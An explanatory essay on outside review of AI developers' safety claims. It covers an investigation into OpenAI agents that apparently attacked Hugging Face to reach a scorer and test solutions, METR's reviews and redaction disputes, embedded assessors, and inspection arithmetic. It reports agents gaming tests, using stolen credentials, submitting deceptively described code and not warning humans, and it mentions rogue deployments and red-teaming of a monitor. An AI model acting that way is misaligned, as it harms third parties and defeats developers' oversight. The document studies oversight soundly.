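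OpenAI's attestation covered the transcripts but not the published report, from which OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of these quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. According to a statement at the front of the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers have to take this on trust from the three people who saw both versions.

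Those three were under some pressure. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing for the analysis. They write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this worry affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims. A reader can accept those claims and still suspect that the tone would have been harsher if OpenAI had had no say over the text or future invitations.

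### Working without the main model

The investigators could not run the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This has little effect on the account of what the agents did, which comes from records, but it weakens explanations of why they did it.

Wijk and colleagues think that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. ExploitGym estimates that about 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Forlini reports OpenAI's finding that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22 per cent. This fits the explanation, but agents with hard tasks may also have run for longer and so had more time to write messages. One could test the explanation by giving the same model only solvable tasks and seeing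 whether it still cheated, but nobody outside OpenAI could run that experiment.

### Relying on AI to read the records

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so three people could not read 1,300 of them in six days. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading for them. One of its analyses missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told the New York Times that the AI analysis was above all "very credulous". In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description. The model that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive.

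The same model had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident. The investigators found no case of it lying to them, but they say they might not have noticed. They also think a capable person with enough time would have made far fewer of these errors. They say that without AI they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available. If people or another company's model had reread a random selection of the records, that would have shown how much the choice of reader mattered.

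A researcher can easily check the AI's claim that a particular action wrote a certain message by looking at that place in the transcript, but to check a claim that something never happened, she would have to reread everything. The evidence on completeness is therefore fairly reliable despite this weakness, as are the passages that the researchers read themselves. Their impression that agents rarely tried to deceive humans, as opposed to automatic checks, is much less reliable.

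They also found no agent that tried to warn a human about the attack, and only three to six that considered doing so. The AI could have missed a warning, but OpenAI took about a week to learn that its agents were responsible, which suggests that no warning reached it.

The conclusion about motive is somewhere in between. Before the investigation, The Decoder described the attack as an attempt to steal test solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of earlier attempts. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or earlier attempts as the main motive for about 30 per cent. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and they consider the two motives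 hard to separate. It seems safe to say that many agents wanted to understand the scorer, but it is only probable that this was the main reason for the attack.

### Who decides what an investigator may see

Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objects to the restrictions themselves. She points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property, and thinks AI companies could allow the same. The investigators mostly reply that OpenAI was forthcoming, answered their questions and shared more data than it had first offered. This is evidence for their report, but it does not resolve Khlaaf's objection, because OpenAI could have refused at each step.

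The same voluntary system leaves the public record of such incidents incomplete. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US House of Representatives who supports mandatory reporting, told the New York Times that he believed the attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies choose whether to report. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, but it used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and nobody outside the companies has a second list to compare with METR's.

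## Reviewing an AI developer's own safety evidence

Outsiders rarely get to investigate an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. More often, a frontier AI developer writes a risk report arguing that its latest model is safe enough, and an outside group reviews the report. METR, which supplied two of the three Hugging Face investigators, has published a series of these reviews since 2025. How much a review proves depends on what kind of review it was, what the reviewers saw, and what the developer let them publish.

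### Four kinds of review

Suppose the factory sends the regulator a report concluding that its tank is safe. She could critique the argument by checking whether the conclusion follows from the results, and might notice that the factory tested the tank in July but makes claims about January. She could review the methods, checking whether a ten-minute test would reveal a slow leak. She could repeat the tests, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the auditors' pollution readings. Or she could make an independent assessment, deciding for herself what might go wrong with the tank and how to look for it.

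| Kind of review | A mistake it can expose | A mistake it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Critique of the argument | The conclusion goes further than the results | The results are false |
| Review of methods | The test could not have found the defect | The factory did not run the test as described |
| Repeat of the tests | The factory misread or misreported a result | Nobody tested for the right danger |
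| Independent assessment | The factory overlooked a danger | The factory withheld the records that would have revealed it |

More work does not always make a review more informative. If a factory's leak test can't detect slow leaks, repeating it will produce the same misleading result, but spending an hour examining the method might expose the problem.

Evaluators who run their own tests still have to take the developer's word for some things. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR decide that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Those answers were attestations, so METR's conclusion depended partly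 on OpenAI's honesty.

### Access and assurance

Developers often say that they gave a reviewer "deep access", which is a vague term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock et al., January 2026) divides access into model access, information and time. With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers, while "white-box" access also lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings. The paper defines three levels. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, AL2 combines an intermediate "grey-box" access with substantial information, and AL3 combines white-box access with comprehensive information.

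The separate parts are probably more useful than the levels, because a developer can be generous with one part and restrictive with another. SecureBio received a model but had only four days to test it. In the autumn of 2026, METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data without using the company's unreleased models, so its work doesn't fit any of the three levels.

Access is what a reviewer is given to examine, and assurance is how confident she can be in her conclusion. A reviewer could have a great deal of access and still provide little assurance, for example if the developer chose every document she read. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, AAL-1, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, AAL-4, auditors check the developer continuously, using methods that should work even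 if the developer tries to deceive them.

### METR's reviews up to May 2026

In October 2025, METR published a review of OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download. OpenAI had studied how dangerous someone could make such a model by training it further. METR's *Updates* describes the review as a set of recommendations for those experiments and OpenAI's response. Such recommendations can improve an experiment without confirming its results.

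Five days later METR published a review of a whole argument, Anthropic's report on the "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage risk is the danger that a model might take harmful actions on its own that later contribute to a catastrophe, and the report argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be hidden from the public. METR also asked for more evidence and received some of it in writing and some in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result.

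METR thought this was much closer than earlier work to the scrutiny it wanted, but admitted that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. That is a serious limit, because readers who already trust the developer need a review least. The review could still catch honest mistakes, such as gaps in reasoning or unsupported claims. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version, and found that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly (METR, 2026).

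METR's next review of an Anthropic report, in May 2026, was much more critical. It covered the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI might automate research and development, including the research that produces better AI. Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 doing this was very low, but METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

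One problem was Anthropic's survey of its staff about their use of the model. METR thought the survey had too few participants, answer options that were too coarse, and badly framed questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find such questions hard to answer accurately, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". To see why the number of participants matters, suppose a company asks ten randomly chosen researchers whether a model could replace them, and all ten say no. Even if 26 per cent of all its researchers would have said yes, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of getting that result.

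METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI that greatly speeds up research might also be dangerous, even if people still do part of the work. This objection turned out to be important, because METR found signs of such a speed-up at Anthropic a few months later.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The tests are the better evidence, since a company whose model had automated its research might not announce it. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if its only evidence had been what was in Anthropic's report. A reader who learned only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would miss this, which is the most useful part of the review.

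METR published two versions of this review. One assesses the report as METR first received it, and the other reflects changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the original review. Revising a report after criticism improves it, but can also hide how weak the developer's reasoning was before anyone checked it. METR noted that the report relied heavily on non-public material, including the survey, internal tests of research ability, and monitoring for signs of faster progress, but didn't examine whether Anthropic was right to leave certain evidence out of the public report.

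### A report on four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was closer to an independent assessment, because METR chose the question. METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

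METR concluded that agents in February and March could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months. METR needed the companies' approval to release their non-public information, but not to publish the report itself. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments.

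The main weakness was that any company could leave the project before approving information for the report, and METR would not tell the public. Four companies took part to the end, but readers cannot tell whether any others left. A company that expected an embarrassing result could leave, so the companies that stayed might look safer than the industry as a whole. METR says it offered this option partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

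METR says that, because of that dependence, it was also slow to object to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out a weak claim is usually good practice. But if an evaluator demands stronger evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones, the report will favour the companies even if every sentence is true.

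The report begins with a statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is rather like an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts, which the auditor can qualify if something important is missing. METR itself decided what counted as important, and it admits that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without the report noting it. Even a statement with no exceptions therefore doesn't mean that readers have seen everything.

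### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR began a more ambitious study in August 2026 to find out whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI to do the research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them. METR published the result on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

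METR's work lasted from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. They used free computing from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. METR's list of what it saw, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff.

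Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive and excluded certain topics from the interviews. Midway through the review, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion about this, so Anthropic was not suppressing one. But Anthropic presumably knew its own figures, and readers can't tell whether they influenced the decision to drop the check.

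METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", those with a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Most, but not all, of the team thought the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

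The public evidence for this comes mainly from an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Anthropic has its own version, based on one by the research group Epoch AI. To estimate the acceleration, METR compared how quickly the index rose before and after October 2025. For example, if it had risen by 10 points a year before then and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one would be 1.9.

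| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence the public cannot see | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| The index, in METR's main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The index, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

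The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Changing METR's assumption about how the difficulty of test questions varies can lower the estimate to as little as 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make normal progress afterwards look fast.

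Mowshowitz reports that including the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, a figure Anthropic had published earlier, to about 1.9. Someone who could study only released models would have had weaker evidence of a lasting change.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. Its guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. If Anthropic is now improving its models twice as fast as before, it would be improving them about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR called its guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

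In informal Slack polls, the company's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa points out that a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a long training run, so the company as a whole speeds up much less than she does.

METR found no sign that a bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, would stop progress in the next twelve months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more information, so further information might have changed it again.

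### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions and disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence included important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR said that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

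Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its policy on safety thresholds, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still reviewing, and promised that the company would soon publish its own analysis.

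The argument is strongest for details of the training methods, because a competitor could copy them. It seems weaker for a forecast, which could reveal how fast Anthropic expects to move without revealing how. Outsiders can't tell whether the redacted forecast would give away anything useful without seeing it. Withholding information from competitors also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, so outsiders can't tell from the redaction whether that interest or the danger of helping competitors mattered more.

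Critics mainly object that the public must take so much on trust. Brinsa argues that although METR controlled the conclusions, Anthropic controlled the evidence. He also objects to the delay, because a new model may already be helping to build its successor while the public is still reading about the previous one. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full version. This would partly address McCandlish's concern, since officials could read the evidence without giving it to other developers. However, the report would be more likely to leak if more people read it.

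### Two versions of the August report

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's early indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

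The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and the company had a reason to think the true figure was lower. But readers could not tell from "not yet by a factor of 2" whether the figure was 1.97 or 1.2. The wording also left out Anthropic's uncertainty about whether the figure was below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

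Anthropic has a threshold for acceleration that is meant to warn it before the risks become severe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the study as her colleagues' work, went further. Mowshowitz quotes her as saying that, from her reading of the report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

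Readers could not have discovered this difference from the public report alone. It was revealed by someone who had both versions and Anthropic's permission to describe the difference. Anthropic deserves credit for giving that permission, and the episode is a strong argument for giving reviewers the private version of every risk report. But the public learned of the difference only in November, almost three months after the original statement.

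### Believing a verdict without the evidence

METR said that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal. Readers can still learn something from that judgement, because METR is more likely to report a doubling if progress has doubled than if it has not, but it is hard to know how much more likely.

Suppose a reader initially thinks Anthropic's progress is equally likely to have doubled or to have hardly changed. She believes METR would report a doubling eight times in ten if it had happened and two times in ten if it had not. A report of a doubling then has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises her estimate of the probability that progress doubled from 50 to 80 per cent. If she suspects that incomplete data from Anthropic would have led METR to report a doubling five times in ten when none had happened, the ratio falls to 1.6 and her estimate rises to only 62 per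 cent.

She has some reason to trust the verdict. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it expected. METR also published reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work.

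However, nearly all the internal evidence came from Anthropic, and METR knew that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It is also hard to say which result Anthropic would have preferred. The company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome rapid progress. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, and faster progress could bring Anthropic nearer to its own safety thresholds. A reader therefore doesn't know whether to adjust the estimate up or down to correct for the company's bias.

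McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but the assessor should not treat his agreement as a second source, because he and METR were looking at the same company's data. If those data were misleading, both could be wrong for the same reason. His agreement does make it less likely that METR misunderstood what it saw.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence, but METR's figures give little support to this. The public index suggested 1.9 times, and after seeing everything METR estimated about 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3 that is slightly wider than the confidence interval. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The hidden evidence may have persuaded METR that the change was real, but apparently not that it was much larger than the index suggested.

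The conclusions also deserve different amounts of confidence. A reader can partly check the claim that progress has accelerated, because the index and its interval are public. She has much less reason to rely on the claim about bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted the details and METR had changed its mind about them more than once. If she had to act on the report, she could reasonably prepare for continued acceleration without treating it as established.

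### Anthropic's three levels of access

McCandlish said that this study was separate from Anthropic's newer programme of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that no standards yet existed for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it. A month later, the company announced that six METR employees had started work under the programme. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own.

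NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, describes three levels of access that Anthropic was developing:

| Level | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish | Known example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Their findings, without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
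| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Much the same as at the second level | METR |

Evaluators at the second and third levels can publicly challenge a redaction, as long as they don't reveal what it covers. This should discourage the company from hiding a result merely because it is embarrassing. But a reader who hears only that METR objects to a redaction and Anthropic defends it can't judge who is right unless someone else can look at the passage.

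An evaluator's right to publish may matter more than how much access she has. At the first level, readers can't tell whether an evaluator found nothing wrong or Anthropic refused to approve her criticism, unless she is free to disclose the refusal. An evaluator at the second level has seen less than METR, but her silence about a problem is more informative because she didn't need permission to mention it.

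Even at the third level, evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Customer data may have little to do with most questions about a model's risks, but the model's architecture could be relevant. One person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that companies and evaluators kept disagreeing because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also matter for judging risk.

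Anthropic says any redactions at the third level will be "narrowly defined". In the eleven-week study, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed a great deal. METR's first report under the new terms will show whether the changes make much difference. METR has asked every developer to let it describe the limits of its access, and it has promised to do so in that report.

### OpenAI's four assessors

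On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In October, one of those groups, METR, had published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to get round the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new weaknesses. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected systems in use, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified this. The evidence for the repairs, unlike that for the weaknesses, is therefore still only OpenAI's attestation.

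The four new assessments differ a good deal:

| Assessor | Its task | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
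| Transluce | Judge the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to monitor and correct their training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce is mainly reviewing methods, and METR is making its own assessment of one training run. Goodfire's work is harder to call a review. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work for OpenAI. The work may well make the models safer, but the public should not count it as an independent check just because OpenAI announced it alongside three others.

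Apollo has the most difficult task, because three of the four claims it will examine are that something did not or does not happen. One is that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's control while its staff were using them. A single attempt would disprove this claim, but if Apollo finds none, its conclusion depends on whether OpenAI recorded everything and gave Apollo the right records. Apollo's agreement lets it report questions it could not assess, which should help readers tell a thorough search from a limited one.

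Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also has an unusual rule that Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it in some other way. This protects OpenAI from a report based on a misunderstanding or office gossip. It also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish an employee's criticism when no document supports it. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something an employee said, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

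OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These reasons may be hard to separate in practice, since a record of a model deceiving its developers would be unfavourable to OpenAI and might also contain confidential details of how OpenAI trained the model. Apollo's right to explain the effect of each redaction is therefore a more useful protection than the rule about OpenAI's motives.

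Critics say these arrangements fall short of Sam Altman's commitment in September that OpenAI would give evaluators access like an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (NPR story carried in MPR News, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. When contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

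That last rule is particularly hard to reconcile with the purpose of the programme. An employee who thinks her managers are ignoring a danger has good reason to speak to an assessor without their knowledge. The approved employees may be honest and knowledgeable, but OpenAI chose them, and an assessor who speaks only to them may never learn who else she should have asked.

OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review. An assessor with a narrow question may not need everything an employee can see, but a narrower question also yields less information about the company as a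 whole.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what the investigators examine. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so readers have reason to check the article's account. The main facts are easy to confirm because they come largely from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed in October.

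The criticism is fair about control over the evidence, but the findings may still have value. If METR finds serious misbehaviour in the training run that OpenAI selected, the restrictions will barely weaken that finding, because OpenAI had no evident reason to steer METR towards it. If METR finds nothing, readers will need to know how OpenAI chose the run, which records METR could search and whom it could ask.

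## When inspection is possible and what it is worth

The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI had to negotiate for much of what they saw. Before negotiating, an assessor should ask whether what she wants to inspect still exists, whether she could examine it lawfully and safely, whether she would understand it, and whether anything she might find would change her decision.

The factory's tank still exists, but the pressure test ended months ago, so nobody can inspect the test itself. The regulator can study the gauge trace or order a new test, but a new test would show the tank's condition after further corrosion. Developers also change AI models by updating them. Charnock and colleagues, who proposed the access levels AL1 to AL3, argue that evaluators need lasting access to one version of a model so that others can repeat their tests. The model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was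 a borderline case because OpenAI still had it in encrypted form but said that nobody could use it.

Information may exist but be illegal or dangerous to inspect. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with deep access could leak a developer's trade secrets, or use a version of the model without its safeguards to help with a cyberattack. They think companies can probably control these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of which files a visitor opened, and reading rooms on company premises. If a supplier refuses access for safety reasons, the assessor can ask which of these measures it considered and why they wouldn't work. She can also propose a check that reveals only the result.

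An assessor's ability to understand information depends on its format as well as her training. An engineer who could find a repeated pattern in a spreadsheet within minutes might miss it in 400 printed pages.

The easiest of these questions to answer is whether a finding could change her decision, because she needs only her own estimates and doesn't have to get anyone's permission.

### The value of inspecting one tank

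After the factory's letter, the regulator put the chance of a defect at 4 per cent. Suppose that accepting a defective tank means a loss of 100, in whatever units she prefers, that rejecting a sound one means a loss of only 5, because the factory replaces it free, and that a correct decision means no loss. If she accepts the tank, her expected loss is 0.04 × 100, or 4. If she rejects it, her expected loss is 0.96 × 5, or 4.8. Without an inspection, she should accept it.

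A perfect inspection is worth up to 4, because it would remove the expected loss of 4 by letting her reject the tank only if it was defective. She should rely on the letter if an inspection costs 6, but pay for one that costs 3, even though 96 inspections in 100 would only confirm what the factory wrote.

The value depends on how close she already is to changing her mind:

| Chance of a defect | Expected loss if she accepts | Expected loss if she rejects | Most that a perfect inspection is worth |
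|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 4.95 | 1 |
| 4% (after a letter saying "passed") | 4 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 4.8% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 10% (before any letter) | 10 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 64% (after a letter saying "defective") | 64 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Inspection is worth most at 4.8 per cent, where she has no preference between accepting and rejecting the tank. It is worth less at 50 per cent, even though she is most uncertain about the tank there, because rejecting it costs so little that she would do so anyway.

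For the same reason, higher stakes do not always make inspection more valuable. If accepting a defective tank cost 1,000 instead of 100, she would reject this one without inspecting it, and a perfect inspection would be worth 4.8 instead of 4. The value would rise much more only if rejecting a sound tank were expensive too, for example because the town had no other water supply.

Real inspectors make mistakes. Suppose an inspector detects 80 per cent of defects and wrongly condemns 5 per cent of sound tanks. If the regulator follows his advice, she expects to lose 0.8 from defects he misses and 0.24 from sound tanks he condemns. His inspection is worth 4 minus 1.04, or about 3.

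A weaker test may be worth nothing. Suppose a quick ultrasonic scan flags 40 per cent of defective tanks and 10 per cent of sound ones. When the chance of a defect is 4 per cent, the scan is worth about 1.1. When the chance is only 1 per cent, a flag raises it to 3.9 per cent, still low enough for her to accept the tank. She would accept it whatever the scan showed, so she shouldn't pay for the scan.

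If an assessor can inspect a tank only by cutting it open, she can't use it afterwards, so the inspection is worthwhile only for what she learns about other tanks.

### Checking a sample

Suppose the factory has sent the regulator 2,000 test records, of which 5 per cent are false. If she checks n records at random, the probability that all of them are genuine is about 0.95 to the power n. For 59 records this is just under 0.05, so she has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that is false. She would need to check about the same number if the factory had sent 200,000.

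| Share of records that are false | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures are for a very large set of records. As a rough rule, she can divide 3 by the share she wants to detect.

Sampling is good at exposing widespread falsification but poor at finding one important lie. If only one of the 2,000 records is false, checking 59 gives a 3 per cent chance of finding it. She should therefore check the few records that matter most to her decision and sample the rest.

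The arithmetic also assumes that she detects every false record she checks. If she detects only half of them, she needs 119 checks instead of 59. She must choose the records at random herself, from a complete list. If the factory can choose them, or leave the worst ones off the list, she may find no false records even after a thousand checks.

If all 59 records turn out to be genuine, she can say that this result would have been unlikely if 5 per cent or more of the whole set were false, but she still can't conclude that every record in the set is genuine.

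### Inspection as a deterrent

These calculations assume the factory's behaviour is fixed, but a factory that expects an inspection may report more honestly. Robert Townsend analysed a related problem in his 1979 article *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*. In a simple version, an investor puts money into a business whose profits only the owner can see unless the investor pays for an inspection. If the repayment depended only on the profit the owner claimed, he would always claim the profit that required the lowest repayment.

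One solution is for the investor and the owner to agree on a fixed repayment. The investor inspects the business only if the owner says he can't pay, and then takes what it has. This resembles an ordinary loan, with bankruptcy if the borrower can't repay. An owner who can pay gains nothing by claiming he can't, because the investor would inspect the business and find the money.

The investor saves money by checking only reports that would benefit the owner if they were false. For a factory seeking a licence, that report is usually "passed". The regulator has little reason to inspect a tank that the factory calls defective, but most tanks are reported as "passed", and inspecting all of them would be expensive.

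Townsend recognised that random inspection can be cheaper than a rule that always inspects certain reports. Suppose a factory gains 10 from a false "passed" that nobody discovers and loses 90 if an inspector catches it. If the regulator inspects a share q of tanks, the factory's expected gain from lying is:

10 × (1 − q) − 90 × q = 10 − 100q

Lying stops being profitable once the assessor inspects at least one tank in ten. If each inspection costs 2, this costs an average of 0.2 per tank. With a penalty of only 10, she would have to inspect half of the tanks. She can't raise the penalty without limit, because a small factory would go bankrupt before paying a very large one, and a court might refuse to impose it.

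If inspections deter lying, they will find no lies, and someone will propose ending them to save money. Factories would then gain from lying again. Random inspection cannot deter honest mistakes, although it may encourage factories to check their work more carefully.

The experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat fits this account, although random checks were only one of several changes that the researchers made there.

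### Medical trials with and without patient data

Medical journals give unusually direct evidence of how much inspection can change a verdict. A journal normally receives only summary figures for a trial, such as the average age in each group, while the researchers keep the spreadsheet with a row for each patient. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reported on 526 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle, an editor there, had obtained the patient spreadsheets for 153 of them.

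| | With patient data (153 trials) | Without patient data (373 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which he found false data | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Trials he considered fatally flawed | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

He counted copied figures, duplicated rows, impossible values and incorrect calculations as "false data", so some of the cases may be honest mistakes. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought the journal would have had to retract it had the flaws been found after publication.

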